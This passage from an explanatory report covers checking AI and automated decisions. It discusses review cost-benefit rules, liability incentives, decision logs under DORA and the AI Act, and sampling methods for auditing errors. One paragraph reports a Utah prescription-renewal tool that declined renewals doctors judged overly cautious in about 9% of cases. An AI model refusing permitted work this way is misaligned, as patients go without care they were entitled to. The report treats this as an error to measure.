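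- **A stop mechanism** limits failures that continue for some time. It could have saved Knight most of its loss, but it would have been too slow for PocketOS unless it had triggered automatically.

An organisation can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it, as Railway did. The insurer could hold payments to new suppliers for a day so that a checker has time to cancel any that look wrong. Delays don't suit work that depends on speed, such as trading shares, so a firm like Knight relies more on automatic limits.

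### A law that follows the importance of the function

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to have some of these protections since January 2025. It covers information technology in general, including AI systems. Many of its duties depend on whether a system supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, the continuity of its services, or its compliance with financial law.

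If the hypothetical insurer is in the EU, settling claims would probably qualify as an important function and summarising meetings would not. The insurer would have to test the claims system at least once a year. If it bought the system from a provider, the contract would need detailed service levels and rights to inspect the provider, and the insurer would need a plan for ending the contract without interrupting its work. Some duties also apply to less important functions. Firms must have backup procedures and test them periodically. When they restore data with their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source system. The smallest firms have lighter duties.

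DORA partly fills a gap in the AI Act, which doesn't list claims settlement as a high-risk use. But DORA mainly deals with keeping services running and data secure, and doesn't require a person to review individual decisions, so an insurer with excellent backups could still refuse valid claims. DORA also does little for customers outside finance, such as the car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS.

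### Scoring recovery before automating

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose that firms assess these risks before they automate a job. The three work at Santander AI Lab, though their protocol is not official policy at Santander, the Spanish bank. One of its five tests is a resilience score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that automation would leave the firm more fragile. If a job scores 0.70 or more, people keep doing it. The formula is:

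resilience score = 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation

Recovery depends on whether a manual backup exists and how many hours of downtime the firm can tolerate, up to 48. The adversarial part depends on whether the job detects new kinds of threat and how often it passes cases to a human. Correlation increases with the number of automated systems that depend on the job and reaches its maximum at five.

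In one example, a loan-approval job scores about 0.61 and passes this test. It has no manual backup, it can be down for 24 hours, and three systems depend on it. Sorting urgent faults in a firm's live systems scores 0.82 and so stays with people. It also has no manual backup, but the firm can tolerate only an hour of downtime and five systems depend on the work.

The formula gives a manual backup little weight. Adding one lowers the score by 0.10, while each dependent system raises it by 0.06, so two more dependent systems outweigh the backup. The backup question also has only two answers, so a procedure that nobody has practised for years counts as much as one that staff rehearse every month. The protocol's default forecast lowers the resilience score by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable, although the paper warns elsewhere that manual fallbacks atrophy.

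The lab's staff agreed on the weights and the 0.70 threshold in early 2026, based on their own judgement rather than data on real outages. A study comparing the protocol with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet.

One part of the formula seems backwards. A job scores about 0.17 lower if it involves detecting new kinds of threat, which makes it look safer to automate. Yet the paper's case for human roles rests partly on people's ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, so a firm would presumably lose more by automating such a job.

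The score also leaves out how fast errors spread, how long they go unnoticed and whether anyone can undo them. Suppose the insurer's payments agent has a manual backup, can be down for two days, has one dependent system and has the same adversarial score as the loan example. Its resilience score would be about 0.26, far below the threshold, even if the agent could send millions to the wrong account in a minute. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues allow firms to add their own fields, and a good first addition would be the time left to undo a mistake.

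## How much checking is worth its cost?

The time left to undo a mistake affects how much a check is worth as well as when to do it, because catching the mistake too late saves little money. A deployer can combine this factor with four others to estimate whether a check is worth paying for.

### A rule for a single review

A review saves money only if the decision is wrong, the reviewer notices the error, and some of the loss is still preventable. On average, a review pays for itself when:

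*q* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *c*

- *q* is the error rate
- *d* is the detection rate
- *s* is the share of the loss that a catch still prevents
- *L* is the loss per error, including liability exposure
- *c* is the cost of a review

The hypothetical insurer settles 20,000 claims a month with an error rate of 2%. Suppose its handlers recognise 70% of errors (*d* = 0.7) and review each claim before the result takes effect, so catching an error prevents the whole loss (*s* = 1). The average error costs $600, which might consist of $400 to correct the claim and $200 from a 0.2% chance of a $100,000 court award. A review costs $8, which covers about five minutes of a handler's time plus supervision, software and delay.

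The average review then saves 0.02 × 0.7 × 1 × $600 = $8.40, or 40 cents more than it costs. Reviewing all 20,000 claims costs $160,000 a month and saves $168,000, because the handlers catch 280 of the 400 errors. If they caught 66% of errors instead of 70%, the insurer would lose money, so it would have to measure the detection rate precisely to know whether the reviews were worthwhile.

### Reviewing only the riskiest claims

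The average also hides large differences between claims. Suppose the insurer can identify the riskiest fifth of its claims, and that fifth contains 70% of the errors.

| | All claims | Riskiest fifth | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a month | 20,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Errors | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| Error rate | 2% | 7% | 0.75% |
| Cost of reviewing them | $160,000 | $32,000 | $128,000 |
| Errors caught | 280 | 196 | 84 |
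| Loss prevented | $168,000 | $117,600 | $50,400 |
| Net result | +$8,000 | +$85,600 | −$77,600 |
| Break-even loss per error | $571 | $163 | $1,524 |

Reviewing every claim looked slightly profitable only because the gains on risky claims covered the losses on the others. Reviewing only the riskiest fifth leaves the insurer $77,600 a month better off.

The break-even loss in the last row, *c* ÷ (*q* × *d* × *s*), shows when a low-risk claim still deserves a review. If a wrong refusal of medical treatment costs $5,000, the insurer should review such refusals even where the system is wrong only 0.75% of the time.

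The insurer could also spend some of the savings on slower reviews. Doubling the time spent on each risky claim would add $8 per review. At an error rate of 7%, the extra time is worth its cost if it raises the detection rate from 70% to above 89%.

Reviewing only the riskiest fifth leaves 204 errors a month uncorrected. The insurer can still set a minimum level of review for decisions that affect people's rights and apply the rule to everything else.

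### Correct decisions that reviewers overturn

Reviewers also change some decisions that were right. Let *f* be the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn, and *K* the loss from each. A review then pays only when:

*q* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *K*

Correct decisions far outnumber wrong ones, so even a small *f* matters. If each wrongful change costs $200 (*K*), 40 of them a month, or one in every 490 correct decisions, would cancel the insurer's $8,000 gain from reviewing everything. If handlers wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions they review, the insurer loses about $31,000 a month by reviewing everything. It still gains about $78,000 by reviewing only the riskiest fifth, because handlers then see far fewer correct decisions.

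### What a late catch is worth

If the insurer checks claims after paying them, it can't recover some of the money. The table shows the monthly result of the same reviews as *s* falls, excluding wrongful changes.

| Share of the loss a catch still prevents | Reviewing all claims | Reviewing the riskiest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +$8,000 | +$85,600 |
| 50% | −$76,000 | +$26,800 |
| 25% | −$118,000 | −$2,600 |

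Reviewing everything costs more than it saves once *s* falls below about 95%. For the riskiest fifth, the threshold is about 27%, so the insurer can delay those reviews somewhat. If nobody can reverse an action, its *s* is zero as soon as it takes effect, and a later review of that action alone saves nothing.

A late check can still be valuable if it exposes a fault that would otherwise recur. Suppose the insurer traces one wrong settlement to a software fault that would have caused ten more errors. Fixing the fault saves $6,000, which the rule leaves out because it counts only the decision under review.

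### Whether an AI tool can point to its own mistakes

To review only the risky decisions, a deployer has to know which ones they are. In *The Checking Problem*, the independent researcher Ahuja (2026) tested whether an AI tool's stated confidence can help identify them. The study used six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms and checking whether a closing balance adds up. Four AI models did each kind of work in three set-ups, for a total of 72 configurations, and repeated each task three times.

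In the plain set-up, the model received only the task instructions. In another, it also had to cite its sources, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the answer wasn't in the document. In the most elaborate, it also had to check its work against the source and correct it.

Ahuja then estimated how much of the output a person would have to review, starting with the least confident answers, to leave no more than 1% of it wrong. Ahuja chose the cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, so that the estimate wouldn't benefit from hindsight.

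| Set-up | Output a person must review | Configurations that stayed within the 1% limit | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain set-up gave reviewers no confidence rating to sort by, so they had to read everything. It stayed within the limit only because the calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error in what they read, which real reviewers wouldn't do. Adding citations and confidence ratings halved the work but led to three failures. According to the paper's abstract, only the self-checking set-up broke the limit, but the results show that the set-up with only citations and confidence ratings did too.

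The self-check doubled the response time for little benefit. In hindsight, reviewers would have needed to read 47% of its output to stay within the limit, so the 44% figure probably looks good partly because too many errors got through.

The confidence ratings were also fairly weak. Ahuja measured how often a wrong answer received a lower rating than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.63 with citations and 0.65 with the self-check. The insurer's ability to put 70% of errors in a fifth of its claims corresponds to a score of about 0.76, so the insurer would probably need other signals as well, such as the size and type of each claim.

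Such signals also make the 100% figure less alarming. Every model extracted all the fund terms correctly, even in the plain set-up. A firm that had measured this could safely skip many of those reviews, even without confidence ratings. Checking balances was much harder. Accuracy averaged 80%, and one model scored only 32%.

A successful demonstration would not have revealed these differences. Of the 72 configurations, 57 got everything right in at least one run on one case, but only 32 met Ahuja's stricter standard for accuracy, consistency, genuine citations and useful confidence ratings. Three configurations met the accuracy requirement but failed on other parts of the standard.

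The study is small, and the difference between 17 and 16 successes could easily be due to chance. Four of the six kinds of work used synthetic documents, which are tidier than real ones, so Ahuja expects worse results in practice. The acceptance standards also reflect one practitioner's judgement. The 49% is therefore a rough first estimate of what citations and confidence ratings can save.

A fixed error limit can also conflict with the cost rule. After reviewing the riskiest fifth of its claims, the insurer would still have 204 errors, or 1.02%, just over Ahuja's limit. To meet the limit, it would have to review low-risk claims at a cost of $1,524 for each error caught, when an error costs $600. That makes sense only if a regulator or contract requires the limit, or if the $600 leaves out an important cost.

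### People who adapt to the checks

The discussion so far assumes that checks don't affect the number of errors. That is reasonable for a system's own mistakes, but people may change what they submit once they learn which claims are reviewed. If the insurer never reviews claims under $1,000, a dishonest customer can claim $990.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, an organisation announces the probability that it will audit each kind of application, and applicants then decide whether to lie. One of its real examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency that runs it can't afford to verify everyone's assets.

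In one of their examples, converted into dollars, half of the applicants qualify for $1,000 and half for $2,000. Anyone caught falsely claiming the larger amount has to pay $4,000, which includes returning the money. If *p* is the probability of an audit, an applicant in the lower group can expect $2,000 − $4,000*p* from lying and $1,000 from being honest. Lying therefore pays more than honesty only if *p* is below 25%.

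The organisation has to choose at random whom to audit, because applicants who knew they would not be audited would lie. With random selection, it can discourage every false claim while auditing little more than a quarter of large claims.

The organisation also has to commit to the audits in advance, because lying would become worthwhile again if it stopped them. Under the cost rule, stopping would seem right once everyone is honest, since the audits then find nothing and *q* is zero. The rule works for errors that don't depend on the checks, but it undervalues checks that deter people.

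Higher penalties allow fewer audits. In the example, a penalty of $8,000 would halve the necessary rate to 12.5%. But Das and colleagues assume that audits always expose a lie and never penalise an honest applicant. If audits caught only 70% of lies, the organisation would need to audit about 36% of large claims at the original penalty. If audits sometimes blamed honest people, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did, a higher penalty would also harm them more. The analysis also assumes that applicants know the audit rates and respond to them rationally, which real applicants may not do.

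The insurer could therefore keep a random check on its 16,000 low-risk claims. A 2% sample means 320 reviews, which cost $2,560 a month and directly prevent only about $1,000 of losses. The rest of the cost pays for deterrence and an estimate of the error rate, though a good estimate may need a different sample size. A 2% audit is a weak deterrent. Even if it caught every lie in the claims it reviewed, the penalty would have to exceed $5,000 to deter someone who stood to gain $100.

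### The same comparison in negligence law

The Hand formula, which American courts may use to judge negligence, makes a similar comparison. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the ropes holding a group of barges in New York harbour, and the barges broke loose. One of them, the Anna C, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak, and the Anna C sank with its cargo of flour.

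Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

The court also asked what the missing employee could have prevented. It did not blame the owner for the collision, because the tug's crew would have ignored any protest about the ropes. But an employee on board would have noticed the leak, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat with their pumps. The owner therefore recovered all of its collision damage but had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Whether a person would have noticed the problem corresponds to *d* in the review rule, and how much of the loss they could still have prevented corresponds to *s*.

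Leaving those factors out can give the wrong answer. For the insurer, *P* × *L* is 0.02 × $600 = $12 per claim, more than the $8 cost of a review. A court that compared only these numbers would call the insurer careless for not reviewing every claim. But if handlers caught only half the errors, a review would prevent $6 of losses, and skipping it would be reasonable.

Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the version economists use today. In the standard economic model, which Shavell sets out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the right amount of care minimises the cost of care plus the remaining expected harm. Extra care is worthwhile only while it reduces expected harm by more than it costs.

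Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, proposes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that courts use the Hand formula to judge human oversight of AI. Htin accepts that the formula is hard to apply. Some AI tools detect tumours from patterns that no doctor can see, and Htin argues that the burden of checking such a result "effectively approaches infinity". When nobody can say which precautions were reasonable, courts may assume after an accident that somebody must have been careless.

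The review rule describes the tumour case more accurately. A doctor can look at the scan for five minutes at an ordinary cost, but the detection rate is close to zero, so this kind of review is useless. The hospital should look for another precaution, such as comparing the tool's past results with later biopsies.

To make the formula workable, Htin would turn the vague burden into three specific duties:

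- The deployer must design the work so that people can oversee it, for example by having a judge record a view before seeing a risk score, and must train them for the system's failures.
- The developer must follow a recognised standard for managing risk, or a court will presume it negligent when its system causes unexplained harm.
- Both must monitor the system in use and report serious failures to a central database.

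The database would probably help most, because a single deployer may see too few serious failures to estimate their probability. But Htin goes too far in suggesting that a deployer's breach will be "mathematically evident" if it skips the design steps to save money and harm follows. A court would still need to know how many errors a better design would have caught. Following a standard doesn't settle this either, because a firm can complete every step and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

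### Why a firm may check too little

In the Hand formula, *L* is the whole injury, no matter who suffers it, but a firm that minimises its own costs counts only the part it expects to pay for.

Suppose every error at the insurer is a wrongful refusal that costs the customer $600, and the insurer pays only if the customer takes action. If one customer in four does, each error costs the insurer $150 on average. Even for the riskiest fifth of claims, review breaks even only if each error costs the insurer $163. Reviewing those claims would cost the insurer $32,000 a month and save it only $29,400, so it would review nothing, although the reviews would prevent $117,600 of harm.

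Many victims don't sue, because a lawsuit costs too much or they don't know who harmed them. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software made the decision. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) gives this as a reason for governments to look for violations themselves. But violations still go unpunished if the regulator rarely finds them. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) treats breaking the law as a choice that depends on both the probability of conviction and the punishment. If skipping a required review saves an insurer $32,000 a month, a 1% monthly chance of a $1 million fine isn't enough to deter it, because the expected fine is only $10,000 a month.

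A firm with few assets has less to lose from being held liable. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, since they can't pay more than they have. A small company with a powerful AI agent could be in this position.

The legal rule affects how serious this problem is. Suppose a company with $4 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. Better checking costs $30,000 a year and halves that chance, preventing an average of $50,000 of harm a year. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm only up to its $4 million, so checking saves it an average of $20,000 a year and it doesn't buy the checks. Under negligence, the checking counts as reasonable care and frees the company from liability, which saves it an average of $40,000 a year, so it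 buys them.

That advantage depends on what courts can observe. Shavell notes that courts can't include a precaution in the standard of care if they can't observe it. They can easily find out that a firm employs reviewers, but they have a much harder time learning how closely those reviewers read each file. Negligence law could therefore encourage firms to hire reviewers but give them little time for each file.

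Blame may also fall on the reviewer instead of the firm. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the family, while the driver who was supposed to monitor the car was charged with negligent homicide. Htin uses this case to argue that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge". A firm that expects its reviewers to take the blame has less reason to make sure they can do their job.

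Some firms check enough, and some may check too much. If customers can see how risky each firm's product is, they will pay less for a risky one, which gives firms a reason to be careful even without lawsuits. This works poorly for insurers when customers can't compare their error rates, and it doesn't protect job applicants, who aren't the employer's customers. Firms may check too much if courts sometimes mistake good care for carelessness, because extra checks protect them against an unfair ruling.

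### Remedies and their drawbacks

The simplest way to correct for harm that often goes unpunished is to make the firm pay more when it is caught. Polinsky and Shavell show that if enforcement effort is fixed, the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. With one customer in four taking action, the insurer would owe each of those customers $600 ÷ 0.25 = $2,400, and its expected cost per error would return to $600.

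Legal limits can keep the expected fine below the harm. If a deployer's weak oversight causes €10 million of harm and the regulator has a 5% chance of finding out, the fine would have to be €200 million for the expected fine to equal the harm. Under the AI Act, the maximum for a deployer with a turnover of €2 billion will be €60 million, so its expected fine would be at most €3 million. Regulators can also raise the probability of detection, but inspectors cost money. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that it is usually worth tolerating some violations to save on enforcement.

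Higher fines do little against a firm that can't pay them. Shavell discusses several alternatives, all of which have drawbacks:

| Remedy | How it could improve checking | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance | The firm pays for the expected harm through its premium | If the insurer can't observe the checks, the firm may check less than before |
| Minimum assets | The firm has more to lose | It excludes firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case |
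| Liability for a parent company or contractor | A richer company with some control can insist on better checks | More parties to sue, and higher legal costs |
| Safety regulation | The firm has to check before any harm occurs | The regulator may not know which checks are worthwhile |
| Criminal liability | A prison sentence deters people who have no money to lose | Punishment is expensive for society |

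Compulsory insurance is the hardest of these to get right, because it can weaken a firm's incentive to prevent accidents. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $200 million in assets that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If its premium doesn't depend on how well it trains its staff, the company may spend less on training than if its own $200 million were at risk. Insurers of AI systems could also struggle to match premiums to the care a firm takes, since it is easier to confirm that a firm keeps a decision log than to judge the quality of the reviews behind it.

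One drawback of minimum asset requirements, described in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), is that they may keep out small firms whose work is worth its risks. A start-up whose AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm could easily pay $10,000 a year for that risk, but might never have $1 million in assets. A tax equal to the expected harm would let the start-up operate and still charge it for the risk, provided the government could estimate the probability.

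Regulation and liability can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares them partly by who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay damages, and how likely it is to escape a lawsuit. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator could require the insurer to have a human review every refusal of serious medical treatment, because some of those patients may be too ill to sue. It could leave small payments to liability law, since the insurer knows better than any regulator which of those claims its system tends to get wrong.

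## How are logged AI decisions checked after the fact?

To work out whether a review is worth its cost, an organisation needs to know how often its AI system is wrong. It can find out by reopening past decisions. Checkers agree on what counts as an error, draw cases from the decision log, judge them afresh, settle their disagreements, correct the cases that went wrong and trace the cause. This depends on a log designed in advance, because some of the evidence exists only at the moment of the decision.

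### Deciding what counts as an error

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates the families of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. According to Task & Purpose, it decides some claims with a tool that extracts data from documents such as death certificates and then applies coded rules. If the tool grants a claim, it also generates the decision, and the family receives a letter. The rules are fixed, unlike a language model's behaviour, but an auditor can check both in much the same way.

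*Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death* (2026), by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general (VA OIG), examined a sample of these decisions. It found that at least 8,000 of the roughly 8,100 decisions covered, or the letters about them, left out findings in the family's favour and had other problems, such as incomplete summaries of the evidence. This finding is the basis for the headline of WFDD's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026). But VA OIG found legal errors in a much smaller share, at least 2%, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments.

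The tool's error rate could therefore be 98% or close to 2%, depending on whether a defective letter counts as an error. Both figures are useful. Most of the families who received incomplete letters probably got the right decision. However, a family with an incomplete letter may not know which facts VA has accepted, and that could make an appeal harder.

Checkers should write down their error categories before they open any cases. The hypothetical insurer might count wrong refusals, wrong amounts and misleading letters separately. It should also judge each decision on the information available at the time. Otherwise, a document that arrived a week later could make a sound decision look like an error.

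Excessive caution can also count as an error. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing software that renews existing prescriptions, and in the first phase a doctor has to authorise every request. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software did not recommend renewal in 28% of cases during the first five months, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions, or about 9% of all cases, overly cautious. Doctors initially questioned a recommended renewal in about 6% of all cases, so an audit that looked only for unsafe renewals would have missed the more common disagreement.

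### What the log has to contain

| What to record | Why a checker needs it | Can anyone rebuild it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, as the system received them | To judge the decision on the same information | Sometimes, if nobody has changed the file since |
| System version, settings and instructions | To link an error to a particular release | Only if somebody kept the old version |
| Sources the system looked up | To see whether a source was wrong or the system misread it | Often not, because databases and web pages change |
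| Output, with any confidence rating | To compare with the checker's own answer | Not reliably, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time |
| Actions and their times | To know what took effect and what to reverse | Partly, from other records such as bank statements |
| What the reviewer saw, did and gave as a reason | To separate the system's errors from the reviewer's | Almost never |

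A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) lists most of these items, along with a unique identifier for each record and links to related records. In the guide's example of a system that helps choose employees for promotion, the log also includes the assessors' notes and the justification for the final decision.

The last row of the table is easy to neglect, but it matters because reviewers make mistakes too. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) took a statistical sample of cases from April to September 2024 in which staff had overridden the claims software's warnings or calculations. It estimated that 9,900 overrides were unwarranted or not properly supported. If VA had stored only the final results, an auditor could easily have blamed the software for the results of those overrides.

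Deployers may also need to show who was responsible for intervening. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends evidence of who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what should make them intervene, and whom they should alert.

An organisation can test its log with little effort by asking someone outside the team to reconstruct ten old decisions from it. Any information they can't find is probably missing from thousands of other entries too.

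### Protecting the log and the people in it

After a serious failure, staff may be tempted to alter the record. AESIA therefore wants logs to be complete, authentic and free of unauthorised changes. A common safeguard is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If somebody edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one used in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the organisation should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. This exposes tampering, but it can't show that an entry was accurate when the system wrote it.

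A log detailed enough to reconstruct a medical claim also contains medical details. Data protection law requires the insurer to delete these when it no longer needs them, but removing an entry would break the chain of hashes. The insurer can instead store each customer's details in a separate encrypted file and put only that file's hash in the chain. When the details are due for deletion, the insurer destroys the file's encryption key, which makes them unreadable and leaves the chain intact.

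Storage is rarely the main obstacle for a system like the insurer's. At 5 megabytes a claim, 20,000 claims add 100 gigabytes a month, which is manageable. Recordings, or the full history of a busy AI agent, can take up far more space. A firm that can't keep everything could store a short record of every decision, plus full records of every suspicious case and a random sample of all decisions. Without the random sample, nobody could later check whether the ordinary decisions were right.

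### How long the AI Act requires logs to last

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The rule takes effect on the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

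The Act specifies what logs must contain for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

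These duties cover only logs that the organisation controls, so a deployer whose system runs on the provider's servers may have no logs to check unless its contract gives it access.

Six months can also be too short to find everyone affected by a fault. The insurer's claims system probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but suppose the insurer adopts the six-month minimum anyway. A fault begins on 1 January and checkers discover it on 1 October. By then the log goes back only to April, so it no longer covers the 60,000 claims from January to March. The claim files may still exist, but somebody would have to reopen them one by one. The insurer would do better to base its retention period on how long customers have to contest a decision and how long faults usually go unnoticed.

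### The unfinished European standard

A draft standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to fill in the details of Article 12. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC opened it for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the final version, systems that conform to it will be presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. The standard is written mainly for providers, but deployers could use it to decide what to ask for when they buy a system.

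The draft interprets traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The insurer's checkers need more, because a system can meet both conditions and still refuse a valid claim.

The draft would require longer log retention than the Act's minimum. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs would have to last until somebody could identify the harm and attribute it. For a medical system, that might take years.

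The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for the technical side of logging. That standard reached its final draft in spring 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). An earlier version, summarised in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), called for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention, and for rules on who may read, write or delete logs.

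CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure to speed up their work on AI. CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote on a standard if the comment stage goes well, and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with the logging standard, it could arrive sooner but with known flaws. So far they have published one standard in support of the Act, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July.

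### How many cases to draw

Suppose the insurer draws 300 of a month's 20,000 claims at random and its checkers find six errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 2%, or 400 wrong decisions that month. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in at least 95% of samples, runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the insurer might have made between 140 and 860 wrong decisions. Quadrupling the sample would roughly halve the width of the range. With 24 errors in 1,200 claims, it would be about 1.3% to 3.0%.

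If the checkers find no errors in 300 claims, the error rate is probably below about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance that all 300 decisions would be correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. The system could therefore still be making almost 200 wrong decisions a month even if the sample contains no errors.

Sources differ on how many decisions will be checked in the second phase of Utah's prescription trial. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases, while the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems describes a later review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. If each patient made one request, a 10% sample would cover 100 decisions, and finding no errors in it would only show that the error rate was probably below 3%. Reviewing every decision would reveal any error that the doctors could recognise.

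Random samples are poor at finding rare errors. If an error occurs once in 10,000 decisions, the chance that it appears in a sample of 300 is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%. The insurer would need to check about 30,000 decisions, more than it makes in a month, for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. If a rare error could kill somebody, it makes more sense to search for the conditions that cause it, or to prevent it.

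These calculations also assume that checkers recognise every error in the decisions they review. If they recognise only 70% of errors, finding six suggests a true error rate of about 2.9%, not 2%.

### Sampling risky groups more heavily

An average can hide a type of case that the system usually gets wrong. MeriTalk reports that VA's inspector general audited the automated processing of claims for veterans' burial costs. The system handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly, but mishandled an estimated 79% of claims for transporting the veteran's remains, about 9,800 in all. It denied some of these claims when it should have passed them to a person.

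Stratified sampling helps expose such differences. The insurer divides its claims into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 60 of the 4,000 riskiest claims, so the insurer might instead draw 150 from that group and 150 from the other 16,000. Suppose the checkers find ten errors among the risky claims and one among the rest.

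Simply adding these up gives 11 ÷ 300 = 3.7%, which is too high because risky claims make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the total. To correct for this, the insurer weights each group's error rate by its share of all claims:

error rate = 0.2 × (10 ÷ 150) + 0.8 × (1 ÷ 150) ≈ 1.9%

The estimate is about 373 wrong decisions a month. The one error found in the low-risk group accounts for 107 of them, because each claim sampled there represents about 107 others. If the checkers had found two, the estimate would have been 480. The insurer learns much more about its risky claims by sampling this way, but its estimate of the overall rate is only slightly more precise.

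Risk-weighted sampling sets each claim's chance of selection according to its risk, such as 10% for payments above $10,000 and 1% for the rest. Each error found among the large payments counts as ten errors in the monthly estimate, and each one found among the small payments counts as 100. The insurer has to record these chances when it draws the sample. Every group needs a chance above zero, or its errors will never appear in the estimate.

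Sampling one group more heavily can also cause misunderstandings. In the audit of survivors' benefits, early results had suggested that claims involving hypertension were more likely to be inaccurate, so the auditors sampled more of them to test this. The Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of VA that runs the tool, objected to the method "in determining that hypertension claims 'are more prone to error'". VA OIG replied that it had made no such finding, and that the stratification had not otherwise affected its analysis or conclusions.

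### Random samples, alerts and complaints

Organisations also find errors by checking decisions that trigger an alert and by listening to the people affected.

| Method | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Estimates the error rate and can reveal problems nobody suspected | Most rare errors |
| Triggered check | Quickly finds known warning signs, such as an unusually large payment | Errors that look normal |
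| Complaint or appeal | Reveals harm that the organisation didn't think to look for | Errors that people don't notice, can't afford to contest or benefit from |

Only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. If half of the claims that trigger an alert turn out to have been decided wrongly, the insurer learns that its alert works, but not how many of the other claims were decided wrongly. Alerts can also detect patterns across many decisions. AESIA suggests an alert for when a promotion system often favours candidates of a particular gender or ethnicity, a pattern that no single case would reveal.

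Complaints can reveal errors too rare for a modest sample to catch. In July 2025, a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed odd scores on essays from the state's school tests, some of which AI had marked. One essay that had received 0 out of 7 deserved a 6. A temporary technical fault had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays across 145 districts, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*.

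At that rate, a random sample of 300 essays would have had about a 43% chance of including at least one affected essay, and a sample of 1,600 would have had a 95% chance. The state was fortunate that somebody compared the scores with the essays. Teachers are more likely to question a score that seems too low than one that seems too high, so if the fault had pushed scores in both directions, complaints alone might have exposed only half of the problem.

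The insurer could use all three methods and keep their results separate. After a complaint about one kind of invoice, it could search the log for similar claims and use the random sample to check whether errors were common elsewhere.

### Judging the cases and settling disagreements

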